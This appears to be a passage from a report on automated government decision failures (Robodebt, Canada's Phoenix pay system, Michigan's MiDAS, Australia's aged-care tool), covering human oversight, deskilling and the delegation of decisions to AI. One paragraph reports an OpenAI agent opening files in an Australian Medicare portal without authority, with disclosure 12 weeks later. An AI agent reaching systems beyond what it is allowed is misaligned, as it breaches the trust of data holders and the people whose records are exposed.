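Letting aged-care assessors override the tool's result would require a change in the law, because the current rules forbid it. In the two earlier cases, by contrast, officials could have stopped simply by obeying existing law. Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, reports that the Senate committee linked the tool's scoring to severe delays and avoidable hospital stays. At the end of November 2026, assessors still had no override, and a bill on automated decisions was pending.

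The opposition's health spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, said the government had ignored the lessons of Robodebt. Her own side of politics had run the scheme, but the Ombudsman's finding on transparency partly supports her claim.

The Ombudsman's office has improved since then. In 2017 it reported seven months after Robodebt's online system fully launched, and its report helped ministers defend the scheme. In 2026 it reported almost a year after the aged-care tool launched, but this report was much more critical, and ministers could not use it to defend the tool. The office may have improved because the government had by then acted on the royal commission's proposals about how departments deal with the Ombudsman, and because it was embarrassed at having been misled over Robodebt.

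### Why three cases are not a trend

| System | Warning lag | Response lag |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Zero | 5 years |
| Targeted Compliance Framework | 17 months | 10 months |
| Integrated Assessment Tool | About 3 months at most | More than 9 months, unfinished |

The response lag in the last column fell from five years in the first case to ten months in the second. But the third case has already run for almost as long as the second, and will overtake it unless the government acts within weeks. If Parliament takes until 2028 to allow an override, the third lag will be about two years, and the three cases will show no consistent improvement.

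The three systems also went wrong in different ways. Robodebt demanded money that people did not owe, the compliance system cancelled payments without authority, and the aged-care tool may be giving people the wrong amount of help. A government might stop unauthorised cancellations faster than false debts, even if it had learned little, because admitting the error costs less.

More recent errors will also tend to look as though officials caught them sooner, because the table can include only errors that somebody has already noticed. If an Australian agency introduced a faulty system in 2022 and nobody notices the fault until 2032, the system cannot appear in the table yet. Robodebt began more than a decade ago, which is long enough for its delays to have become visible. The later systems in the table must be ones whose faults somebody noticed within a few years.

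Public attention is a further complication. After Robodebt, Australian journalists, lawyers and MPs knew what to look for, and Ryan needed only the word "robo" to make her point. This learning probably shortened the warning lag for aged care, but it took place mostly outside the departments. The department that built the aged-care tool launched it without the override its assessors expected or the transparency the royal commission had recommended. Runciman's argument implies something similar, that a democracy gets through its mistakes without becoming much better at avoiding them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the Ombudsman and the Senate committee objected within about a year, which is how resilience is supposed to work, though that reply will be stronger if the law changes.

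## How far correction depended on human expertise

Critics outside the department objected to Australia's aged-care tool within months of its launch. If outsiders can usually object that early without help, a government could automate much more of its work without delaying the next correction. The table groups the people who warned of problems in the three main scandals by their position, and lists what each group needed to know and what its warning achieved.

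| Who raised the alarm | Examples | What they needed to know | Did the warning alone change anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected people | Robodebt recipients, Dutch parents, subpostmasters | Their own pay, receipts or takings | Some individual debts, but the practices continued |
| Frontline and technical staff | Colleen Taylor, Horizon's developers, Richard Roll | How staff had done the work before, or how the software behaved | No |
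| In-house lawyers and lawyers the agency hired | Social Services' lawyers, Sandra Palmen, Simon Clarke | The law, and what the agency was really doing | Only Clarke's, after which prosecutions dwindled |
| Outside experts and lawyers | Terry Carney after he left the tribunal, Eva González Pérez, Jason Coyne, Second Sight | The law, or the software's fault records | Rarely, until a court or parliament took up the matter |
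| Journalists | *Trouw*, RTL Nieuws, *Computer Weekly* | Several victims with the same story, or official documents | No, but victims found each other and politicians took notice |
| Politicians | Pieter Omtzigt, Renske Leijten, British MPs | Which questions to put to those in charge | Partly: a pause in Dutch debt collection and a review of Horizon |
| Oversight bodies | Australian tribunal members, the Dutch and Australian ombudsmen | The law and the agency's files | Individual debts only |

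Clarke came closest to stopping a practice with a warning alone, because the Post Office could hardly keep calling an expert witness whom he, its own barrister, considered unreliable. The Australian government also changed its policy after the Solicitor-General's advice in 2019, but by then it was defending a test case.

Nearly everyone else in the table knew enough but had too little power. Paying for expertise did not help if the agency could shelve the result. Smith, in the trade magazine *Civil Service World*, describes a review of Robodebt that the consultancy PwC began for the department in 2017. PwC found many flaws and clear evidence that the scheme would not achieve its savings. It had drafted 70 pages when the department told it the report was no longer needed.

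### Knowledge inside the agency and outside it

Some corrections required much more inside knowledge than others. Robodebt required very little, because the payslips and the legislation were available outside the department. Dutch lawyers could read the benefits law, but only officials knew how their department had treated the families in the CAF 11 case, and it took years of parliamentary questions to find out. The subpostmasters needed even more inside information, including Fujitsu's error log and testimony from Roll, who had worked there. The human-dependence view is therefore strongest for the Post Office and weakest for Robodebt.

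Automation also threatens some kinds of inside knowledge more than others. Taylor remembered when staff established what people earned, so she noticed that they had stopped. A compliance officer who joined after the change would have had nothing to compare it with, and this kind of knowledge is lost once the people who did the job the old way leave. The lawyers at Social Services had never processed debts, so the new system took no work from them and did not threaten their expertise in the same way. Fujitsu's log falls somewhere between, because the engineers' notes were still useful to Coyne long after some of them had left.

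Outsiders' knowledge depends on access to evidence. In Stewart's collection of lawsuits over algorithms, 17 of the 28 cases in which challengers had no evidence about the system were still unresolved, compared with 31 of the other 140. He suggests that disputes over evidence may cause some of the delay. He proposes a right to test a system by changing the inputs and seeing whether the result changes, without having to sue first or see the code. With that right, a Robodebt recipient could have entered the same annual income with different dates, and the unchanged debt would have revealed that the system was averaging income. Such tests would replace much of the inside knowledge, though someone would still have to know that the dates should matter.

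### Canada's pay advisers

Canada's federal payroll is a better test of what happens when an agency loses its experienced staff than Robodebt, the Dutch affair or the Post Office prosecutions, because the organisations in those three cases still employed people who understood the work. In 2009 the Canadian government began replacing the 40-year-old system that paid its 290,000 employees, and decided to move the pay work of 46 departments to a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. By early 2016 it had eliminated about 1,200 posts for pay advisers, the specialists who process pay and correct errors. It created 460 adviser posts and 90 support posts at Miramichi. It launched the new system, Phoenix, in February 2016.

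Many experienced advisers did not move to the new centre in New Brunswick. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), each adviser handled 184 employees' pay files on average before the move. Officials expected the number to rise to 200 at the new centre and to 400 once Phoenix was running, but in July 2015 it was about 150. The auditors thought this was largely because the advisers lacked training and experience.

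Those advisers were still using the old software, so Phoenix cannot explain the drop of almost a fifth. The distance between the new centre and the departments it served might explain some of it. The centre could handle about 69,000 files but already had 92,000, and officials went ahead with plans to send it another 92,000.

*Lessons Learned from the Transformation of Pay Administration Initiative*, a study the government commissioned from the consultants Goss Gilroy, helps explain why officials took the risk. Federal pay followed more than 80,000 rules, and people told the consultants that a newcomer could need several years to master the work. Hardly anyone except the advisers understood how complicated it was, and some executives reportedly said the project was just "replacing a giant calculator". The government made no formal arrangement for departing advisers to pass on what they knew.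 Their redundancy notices took effect on 1 April 2016, and postponing them would have broken agreements with the unions, so the job cuts became a reason to launch on time.

Phoenix would have caused trouble even if the government had kept every adviser. Its managers had cancelled the only pilot because the software had major defects and they had no time to reschedule it without delaying the launch. To stay within budget, they had also removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including the processing of retroactive pay. The missing functions left advisers with more work to do by hand, just as the government had cut their number.

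Employees could see that their pay was wrong, so nobody had to search for the errors. Even so, *Phoenix Pay Problems*, an earlier audit by the Auditor General of Canada, found that the responsible department took four months to recognise that the problems were serious and about another year to understand them better. By June 2017 the government had underpaid or overpaid people by more than C$520 million. Losing the advisers seems to have greatly delayed the correction of errors but had little effect on how soon people noticed them, although bad management could also account for much of the delay.

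The government has since hired and trained more advisers. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026) reports that the number of transactions waiting at the pay centre peaked at about 618,000 in January 2018 and was still 206,000 in March 2026. Of those, 92,000 were more than a year old, and some of the rest were routine requests that had only recently arrived. After ten years of Phoenix, advisers were still processing three quarters of transactions by hand.

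PIPSC (2026), a union of public service professionals, says the government has spent nearly C$5 billion on Phoenix's failures since 2017. That is about 70 years of the C$70 million in annual savings originally planned. The union claims that by the time Phoenix went wrong, the government had lost the people who could have repaired it. The union has an interest in protecting jobs, but the department largely agrees. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* lists having "reduced capacity too early" among the project's mistakes.

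### Michigan's automated fraud findings

The best-documented change in Michigan's unemployment system is that staff stopped making the decisions, though accounts often mention layoffs as well. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state used a US$47 million system called MiDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud without anyone checking its findings. The state charged penalties of four times the sum in dispute and took money from wages and tax refunds. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases in this period. State officials re-examined some of them and found that 93 per cent of those were wrong.

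One of the accused was Robert Kester, a landscaping worker. He had told the agency that he quit his job, and it refused him benefits for that reason. MiDAS then accused him of fraud, apparently because it had no access to his report. In April 2014 a judge threw out the finding and blamed a glitch in the new system. The agency's own representative conceded that Kester had committed no fraud. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprinted *Detroit Free Press* investigation, describes other cases in which MiDAS could not read documents that claimants had faxed.

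Measured from Kester's case, the warning lag was about seven months and the response lag was 15 months. Judges and claimants found the fault without knowing anything about the software, because a claimant's own copy of a form was enough to disprove the accusation. The agency lost such cases and continued as before, much as Australia's department did. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) cites the state auditor's finding that judges upheld only 8 per cent of the fraud accusations that people appealed. Many people missed the deadline to appeal because the agency had not notified them properly.

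Michigan also lost some of its evidence when the agency transferred old claims into MiDAS. Some records became corrupted or disappeared, and staff could not recreate them even with the previous system. Consultants reported in 2014 that staff found older cases hard because the original documents were often gone. Even an experienced examiner cannot check a decision without the file, so keeping experts may not help an agency that has lost its records.

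The agency also reviewed about 28,000 fraud findings that people had helped to make. State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives results for the first 14,454, of which reviewers overturned 47.5 per cent. That is a poor record for human judgment. It is about half the error rate of the fully automated cases, although the two groups may have contained different sorts of claim.

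In 72 per cent of the reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter and concluded that she had worked in weeks when she claimed benefit. The federal labour department later prohibited this practice. Robodebt made the same mistake, but averaged over 52 weeks instead of 13. The agency's human staff had been following the same bad rule, and their involvement did not expose it. A reversal did not always mean that the claimant was innocent, because the agency dropped these cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and many employers would not.

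By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than US$20.8 million, according to State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Compensation took much longer. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) let victims claim damages for the violation of their right to due process. But the court had ruled in 2019 that the class action could include only people from whom the state first took money on or after 9 March 2015, according to State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022). About 3,000 people shared US$20 million under a settlement that a court approved in January 2024, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024), though MiDAS had falsely accused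 at least 20,000.

### What happens to a skill when software takes over

Canada lost expertise because skilled people left. *Deskilling* is slower. People stay in their jobs but lose the ability to do or judge a task because a system now does it for them.

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, describes an accounting firm that relied for years on software to track clients' fixed assets, such as machinery, and calculate how much value they lost each year. When the firm stopped using the software, its accountants discovered that they no longer properly understood work they were still responsible for. In the researchers' reconstruction, relying on the software made people complacent. They paid less attention to it, stopped practising the task and checked the results less carefully, which made them more reliant on it. Neither the accountants nor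 their managers noticed the decline while the software was working. Because the study reconstructs events at a single firm after the fact, it explains how skill can disappear but doesn't show how often or how fast this happens.

The best-known measurement comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced AI with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after, a fall of six percentage points (95 per cent confidence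 interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was an observational study, so something other than lost skill may have caused the fall. The doctors' detection rate with AI in the later period was 25.3 per cent, also below their earlier rate without it. Since AI usually helps doctors find more adenomas, the later patients may simply have had fewer. Three months is also a very short time for doctors who have done thousands of procedures to lose a skill. The result justifies a randomised trial, but it is a weak basis for predicting what will happen in other professions.

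Newer work suggests that the greater danger may be to people who have yet to learn, which in a benefits office would mean recruits who have never worked out a claim by hand. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software developers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI users scored 50 per cent on average and the others 67 per cent. The AI users finished slightly sooner, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. Developers who had asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who had let it write the code. The experiment tested only immediate learning.

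Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, argues that organisations wrongly assume human skill will return once they withdraw a system. The paper is conceptual and has no measurements of its own, and Frimpong acknowledges that nobody has documented how Amazon's abandoned recruitment tool affected recruiters' judgment. But Phoenix supports the argument, because reopening adviser posts did not immediately restore the lost experience.

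### Whether an override works

An override is useful only if staff recognise the computer's mistakes and are willing to act on them. Automation bias would make both less likely. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three Dutch experiments that tested for this bias. Participants read about teachers, saw a prediction of each teacher's performance, and decided whose contract a school should not renew. The researchers attributed the predictions either to an algorithm or to a human expert. The first two experiments had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the human expert in any of the three experiments.

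Despite that result, officials may still be bad at resisting bad advice, since they may defer to an expert just as readily. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, regardless of its supposed source. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits affair, which had recently been in the news, had made them more alert to discrimination. If so, a scandal can improve oversight for a while. Participants made only one hypothetical decision, without time pressure, so the findings may not apply to officials working through a queue of real claims.

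In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and government, surveyed 41 policies from various countries. Some restrict decisions made solely by computer, some say that staff must be free to depart from the result, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect. They struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm is, and they may override it when it is right and follow it when it is wrong. He argues that the policies also do harm, because they make a faulty system look safe and let the agency blame a junior employee for the system's failures.

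Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public and its representatives could then reject the plan. He does not conclude that computers should decide alone.

The American child welfare hotline is the best counterexample to his pessimism, since workers there largely disregarded risk scores that were wrong. The legal scholar Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts that overseers are fallible but argues that institutions can plan for this by requiring overseers to give reasons, limiting their time in the role and requiring some decisions to be made jointly. In Smith's article, Rich Wentel, a deputy director at Britain's Public Sector Fraud Authority, offers a practical reply. His authority passes suspicious matches to public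 bodies, which investigate and report whether there was any fraud, giving the authority a running count of its false alarms.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different errors. The hotline workers had heard the call and could see that a score did not fit. An official with separate information, enough time and the authority to disagree can catch that sort of mistake. Australia's aged-care assessors meet their patients, so an override would probably help them. Michigan's staff could not catch the averaging in the same way, because the rule they were applying was the mistake. Green's criticism is strongest where the rule itself is wrong. An override would have achieved little for Robodebt officers if their instructions had allowed averaging.

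Overrides can still expose a bad rule if somebody counts them. An agency learns about only one claimant from one overturned decision, but Michigan's agency should have realized that something was wrong with MiDAS when judges rejected 92 per cent of appealed fraud findings.

### From clinics and accounting firms to benefits offices

Colonoscopy depends heavily on spotting small things on a moving screen, whereas benefits work depends more on knowing rules and judging evidence. People may forget rules more slowly than they lose a visual habit, but rules also change, and someone who no longer handles claims may remember outdated ones. No study comparable to the Polish one appears to have measured benefits staff before and after automation. The size of the drop in adenoma detection therefore can't be used to predict what would happen in a benefits office.

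The accounting firm is a closer match because its employees, like benefits staff, applied written rules to financial records and remained answerable for results that software calculated. But the firm faced more pressure to relearn, since its clients needed correct accounts and could take their business elsewhere. A benefits agency can keep issuing wrong decisions to people who have no alternative.

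Phoenix is the best evidence for public administration, because it involved government employees, complicated entitlements and an independent count of how much work the employees could do. It also suggests that the usual danger in government is losing experienced staff, rather than staff forgetting their skills as in the clinic. Agencies automate largely to save on staff, so expertise tends to leave with the people who go. An office that lets its experienced people go loses most of its expertise at once and could need years to replace it, but it may lose much less than the accounting firm did if it keeps them working on the difficult cases.

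Canada's switch to a new pay system will test how much expertise it has rebuilt. Dayforce will start replacing Phoenix in 2027, and officials plan to compare the pay it calculates with employees' existing pay over several pay periods before each department switches. When the figures differ, someone who knows the pay rules will have to work out which is right. In January 2026 the department cut three years from the schedule. Hogan (2026) warned in *Opening Statement of Karen Hogan, Auditor General of Canada* that this would leave much less time to fix existing errors. The government also plans to reduce the public service by about 40,000 jobs from its peak. A spokesperson would not say whether the cuts will include staff at the pay centres, according to Castanet's *Phoenix pay errors continue to haunt public service a decade after launch*.

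## What changes when more decisions are delegated to AI

Conventional software ran Canada's payroll and made Michigan's fraud findings by applying rules that programmers had written. Newer AI systems can also read a medical letter or draft a decision, so they could take over work that still needs a caseworker. Official descriptions from 2026 suggest that governments have only begun to use them this way.

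### What governments leave to AI so far

Services Australia's *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement*, last revised in May 2026, says the agency does not use AI to process claims. It says AI may help with compliance, auditing and decision-making, but a person makes the final decision. Australia's veterans' department (DVA) takes the same position. It has planned to trial a tool to assist staff, and trained officials will still decide claims. The tax office (ATO) includes AI in the data analysis it uses to run the tax and retirement savings systems.

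These assurances cover less than they seem to. Services Australia's *Automation and Artificial Intelligence (AI) use* explains that the agency also lets software process some basic claims with predictable outcomes, but it calls this automation, not AI. Robodebt was automation in the same sense, so a promise to keep AI away from claims would not have prevented it. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* describes a regulator whose online portal calculates fees by automated decision. The regulator says it does not use AI without human oversight, which can be true but would not lead a reader to expect automated decisions.

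The aged-care tool goes further than any of these because assessors cannot change its results. *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, from Australia's national auditor (ANAO), describes a "rules-based algorithm" that sorts older people into funding levels, so the tool is not AI in the sense of a system that learns from data.

The United States has given AI a larger role in decisions about medical care. In January 2026 CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, began a six-year trial called WISeR in six states. Technology companies use AI to assess whether Medicare, the public health insurance mainly for older Americans, should pay for certain treatments, such as skin substitutes and some knee operations. The trial could affect nearly 6.5 million patients, according to Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics* (2026).

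Only a licensed clinician can recommend refusing payment under WISeR. However, CMS's *WISeR Provider Fact Sheet* explains that these clinicians work for the technology companies, whose pay depends at least partly on how much their reviews save. Mondaq's *CMS Releases FAQ Discussing New WISeR Model* lists the safeguards: CMS audits the companies' decisions and can penalise or drop a company that makes too many mistakes, and doctors can resubmit a failed request as often as they like.

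Early figures suggest that the clinicians make a large difference. In Texas, about 62 per cent of requests were approved on first submission and 84 per cent after a doctor's review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, which relays a report by Washington Post Intelligence. Doctors approved 22 of every 38 requests that had not gone straight through. The company may have designed the AI to pass every doubtful case to a doctor, so these approvals don't show that the AI was wrong. But the patients behind those 22 requests would be at risk if someone later removed the doctors to save money.

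In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to flag benefit claims that may be fraudulent. Public Law Project, a legal charity that campaigns on the issue, says the department has admitted that this selection carries a risk of bias and that it has limited ability to monitor that bias. As in the Dutch affair, the model determines whom officials examine.

So far, AI mostly prepares or selects cases, and people still sign the decisions that hurt people. With deeper delegation, those signing would check less, or there would be fewer of them.

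### Twenty thousand decisions a year or a week

The number of people an error harms depends on how fast an agency makes decisions as well as on how long it takes to stop:

wrong decisions before the stop = decisions per week × error rate × weeks until the stop

A hypothetical agency that looks for overpaid benefits can review 20,000 cases a year by hand. It then buys a system that decides 20,000 a week. These are roughly the speeds of Australia's compliance officers before Robodebt and of the online system that followed. In this example, 5 per cent of decisions are wrong with either method, the agency takes two years to stop, and 2 per cent of the people it has wronged complain.

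| | 20,000 decisions a year | 20,000 decisions a week |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in two years | 40,000 | 2,080,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 2,000 | 104,000 |
| Complaints from people wronged | 40 | 2,080 |
| How often one arrives | Every 18 days | About three a day |

At the same error rate and with the same lag, the faster system harms 52 times as many people as the slower one. It would have to stop within two weeks to harm only 2,000.

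After two weeks the agency would also have received 40 complaints, as many as the slower office receives in two years. If agencies acted as soon as they had 40 complaints, the extra speed would do no extra harm. But the time taken by most steps after a warning doesn't depend on the number of cases. A court, for example, needs about as long to hear a test case whether the practice has harmed 2,000 people or 104,000. Higher volume can therefore make a problem noticeable sooner, but it does much less to speed up the response, which took longer than noticing the problem in all three scandals.

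AI might also make mistakes less often. With an error rate of 0.5 per cent, a tenth of the old rate, the weekly system would still wrong 10,400 people in two years, five times as many as the slow office. To wrong no more people than the slow office, it would need an error rate of about 0.1 per cent or lower.

The comparison applies only where automation creates decisions that nobody would otherwise have made, as Robodebt did. When people apply for a benefit, the number of applications stays much the same whoever decides them. Services Australia handled 468.5 million claims of all kinds in 2023–24, according to its *Automation and AI Strategy 2025-27* (2025), and using AI for some of them would not by itself add to that number. In such work, delegation does more harm only if it raises the error rate or lengthens the lag. In fraud and debt recovery, however, volume can grow fiftyfold, because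 agencies have never had the staff to look at most of the cases they could pursue.

### Noticing and complaining

Someone has to notice a mistake before anyone can correct it. A caseworker who collects the facts herself may see that a case is odd. If she receives a finished draft with a summary of the evidence, she may never see a payslip that the system misread or left out. She may also lose the skill to notice that something is missing.

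A person contesting a decision has her own evidence, but she now has to argue against a better-written explanation. Robodebt's letters did not explain how the department had calculated the debt, which at least gave people a reason to be suspicious. A language model can write a clear, courteous letter with plausible reasons for any decision, including a wrong one, and those reasons may not be what produced the decision. Stewart distinguishes explaining a decision from giving someone the means to contest it. A loan applicant rejected for "insufficient credit history" understands the reason, but she cannot check whether the lender assessed her history correctly or treated similar people the same way.

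Good letters could also help a lot. If the department had told the woman who worked from July to December that it assumed she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, she would have seen the mistake at once. An AI system could, at little cost, tell each person what the agency had assumed about them, in a form they could compare with their own records. An agency that prefers not to hear from people could just as cheaply use it to write letters that reassure them without stating those assumptions.

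An outside company will sometimes learn of a fault before the government does. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened files in the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026). OpenAI became aware of this in August (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*) and told the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the event (Jose and Thomas, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*, 2026). The agent was not working for the Australian government, so this was not delegated administration. But an agency that hires a company to run its decisions would also depend on that company's willingness to report faults promptly, unless the contract or the law gave it other ways to find out.

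People who notice a mistake do not always complain. The 2 per cent in the example is invented, and the true share surely varies with how much money is at stake and how hard it is to appeal. Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening* reports that some 800 older people had asked for a review of their assessment, and that people often do not know the reasoning behind their score. Assessors had completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, before the new system began. If they kept up that pace, probably no more than one person in 100 had asked for a review. The share of wronged people who complain may be different, because some of those who did not ask will have been satisfied. Still, people in this case did react to losing the human decision. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that requests for review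 had risen nearly sixfold.

### Being believed and finding the others

A more accurate system can make a justified complaint harder to believe. Suppose that 0.5 per cent of the people who received a correct decision also complain, because they dislike the result or misunderstand it. In the weekly system, 1,000 wrong decisions produce 20 complaints and 19,000 right ones produce 95, so about one complaint in six is justified. If the error rate falls to 1 per cent, the agency receives 4 justified complaints and 99 others, or about one in 26. The official who reads them learns that complainants are usually mistaken, which gives her good reason to doubt the four whose complaints are justified.

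A human signature makes errors harder to correct if the person signing did not check the decision, because the agency can tell a complainant that a qualified official reviewed the case. According to Public Law Project, one Post Office investigator told the inquiry that he was not "technically minded" enough to question Horizon. An official who approves an AI system's draft will often be just as unable to question it, but her approval will look like a second opinion.

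Complaints carry more weight when people discover that many others share them. Conventional software makes shared complaints easier to spot because it repeats its mistakes exactly, which also gives a court one question to decide for everybody. An AI system that interprets documents may misread one person's medical letter and another's employment record. It may even give different answers when it reads the same file twice. Two claimants who compare their cases could find nothing in common and conclude that each has had bad luck, much as the Home Office treated its Windrush cases as separate.

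The aged-care tool shows that even fixed rules can go wrong in different ways for different people. It combines 11 assessment tools, each with its own error rate. If each were right 95 per cent of the time, and their errors were unrelated, 43 per cent of people would have at least one wrong result. Many of these errors would be too small to change the funding level, and some would cancel out. The rest would leave different people with too little care for different reasons.

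But someone with access to many decisions can find a pattern that no single claimant could. Stewart describes a case in which the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law compared a hiring system's results across applicants and showed that it filtered out people over 55. The company, iTutorGroup, settled for US$365,000. An agency can also rerun an old file through an AI system with one fact changed, such as the claimant's age, which it can't do with a caseworker who remembers the file or has retired.

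Only the agency and those it gives access to can run such tests. After the Australian health department published some of the aged-care tool's rules in October 2026, the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use them to reproduce people's results, EconoTimes reports. Access matters more as errors become more varied, because people will no longer be able to expose them with just a payslip and a copy of the statute.

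### Stopping and repaying

Debt collection and prosecution are easy to stop, at least in practical terms. When Australia gave up income averaging, people stopped receiving wrong debts. But switching off a system that approves payments leaves people without an income until somebody else decides their claims.

In the example, even if the agency had kept all the staff who used to review 20,000 cases a year, they would need a year to get through one week of the system's work. The agency could leave a faulty system running, pay everybody provisionally, or let the queue grow. Australia's aged-care service had about 113,150 people waiting for an assessment in October 2025, shortly before the new tool came in, and their average wait was 53.5 days. A minister choosing between a flawed algorithm and a much longer queue might keep the algorithm in good faith.

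Services Australia promises to pause any system immediately if it stops meeting the agency's requirements. This is easy for a digital assistant that answers questions, but for software that decides claims, the promise depends on how well the agency has planned to process claims during the pause. It might keep enough trained staff to handle the most urgent cases and use the previous version of the software for the rest.

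An agency can at least correct or withdraw software everywhere at once. Blycha and colleagues would build this into law with a "legal kill switch" that would end an AI agent's authority to act. The switch would make stopping faster once someone with the power to stop the agent had decided to, but in Australia and Britain the decision was the slow part.

Repayment depends on records and on how alike the errors are. If errors vary, somebody has to check every decision, because nobody knows which 5 per cent are wrong. At an hour per case and 1,600 working hours per person a year, rechecking the slow office's 40,000 decisions would take 25 people a year, and rechecking the fast system's 2,080,000 would take 1,300. The Dutch recovery operation employed almost 1,900 people at the end of 2025, which gives an idea of how many staff individual assessment can require.

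An agency could keep fuller records of AI decisions than people keep of their own. It can store the exact documents a system read, the instructions it received and the version that was running, so that years later an investigator could see what produced a decision. Such records would have helped Michigan's examiners. But investigators also need to know why officials chose a rule, and in the scandals much of that evidence came from emails between officials and from questioning them under oath. Stewart points out that nobody can cross-examine an algorithm. If fewer people take part in a decision, investigators will have fewer emails to find and fewer people to question.

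A government might also try to blame the supplier or the system. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 ruling in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Courts elsewhere may follow that ruling, but a person waiting for a refund gains little if the agency and its supplier first spend three years in court arguing about who pays.

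### AI as a checker

Agencies began using software to look for mistakes in their own decisions before today's language models existed. The US Social Security Administration's Insight program scanned draft decisions on disability benefits and flagged possible errors, such as findings that contradicted each other. A person then decided whether anything was wrong, so the software added a check without removing any existing ones.

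Newer systems could do the same for old decisions. Suppose the invented agency runs a checker over its 2,080,000 decisions, and the checker flags 80 per cent of the wrong ones and 10 per cent of the right ones. It flags 280,800 decisions, of which 83,200 are wrong. At an hour each, 176 people could review the flagged decisions in a year, compared with 1,300 people to review them all. Most of the victims would get their money back years sooner.

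The checker would miss 20,800 people, and the agency would not know who they were. The agency should therefore have staff examine a random sample of the cases the checker passed, to estimate how many mistakes it misses and learn what kind they are. That again requires some people who can still decide a case by hand.

A checker that used the Robodebt manual as its standard would have passed every debt, so someone outside the department needs to set the standard. Two systems built on the same model may also misread the same kinds of document, so their agreement would be weaker evidence that a decision is correct than it seems.

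### Whether earlier detection would have helped

Someone had warned of the problem before it began in Robodebt, the Dutch repayment rule and the Post Office prosecutions, so no checker could have warned earlier. A checker could have helped much more with Norway's travel rule and the Dutch risk model, where the warnings came long after the problems began.

Suppose the two years in the example consist of 13 weeks before the first warning and 91 weeks from that warning to the stop. A checker that found the problem in one week would spare 12,000 people, while halving the response time would spare 45,500.

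Better detection could still speed up the response by producing evidence that is harder to set aside. The lawyers who advised on averaging in 2014 wrote cautiously about a plan, and officials would have found it harder to ignore a weekly count of how many debts disappeared once someone obtained the payslips. But officials can set figures aside too, as they did with PwC's draft on Robodebt and the appeal results in Michigan.

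What happens to the checker's findings therefore matters at least as much as how good the checker is. Missouri corrected its home-care rules before they took effect because outsiders had tested them in public. Sending a checker's results automatically to an auditor, a tribunal or parliament would make it harder for a department to withhold unfavourable findings. A checker that reported only to the managers responsible for the savings would probably have had little effect on Robodebt.

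### AI as an advocate

Claimants could have AI systems of their own. A person who receives a demand could give the letter and her payslips to an assistant, which would explain the deadline, redo the calculation and draft an appeal. This would most help people who cannot afford a lawyer or who give up because the forms are confusing. Nearly all the victims of the scandals faced one of these problems.

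If such help raised the share of wronged people who complain from 2 to 20 per cent, the fast agency would receive 200 justified complaints a week instead of 20. People with correct decisions would also find it easier to complain. If their rate rose tenfold too, they would send another 950 complaints each week. The agency would have a much stronger signal that something was wrong, but the volume of complaints might lead it to automate its replies.

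More appeals would correct more individual decisions, but an agency could lose 200 appeals a week without changing the practice, as Australia's department did on a smaller scale. But the losses would be harder to hide. An advice charity whose AI assistant had helped several thousand people would have their letters and outcomes. A language model could easily sort these by cause, a tedious job for a volunteer, so the charity might find a common fault even when each client's letter looked different.

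An AI assistant advocating for a claimant can read the claimant's papers but not the agency's system, which limits the evidence it can obtain. Stewart's proposed right to test a system with altered facts would provide some of the missing evidence. He suggests that licensed representatives run the tests when the stakes are high. An assistant could plan hundreds of tests for such a representative in an afternoon. Some people would also use the tests to learn which answers bring the most money, so an agency has a fair reason to want limits on them.

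### AI as an objector

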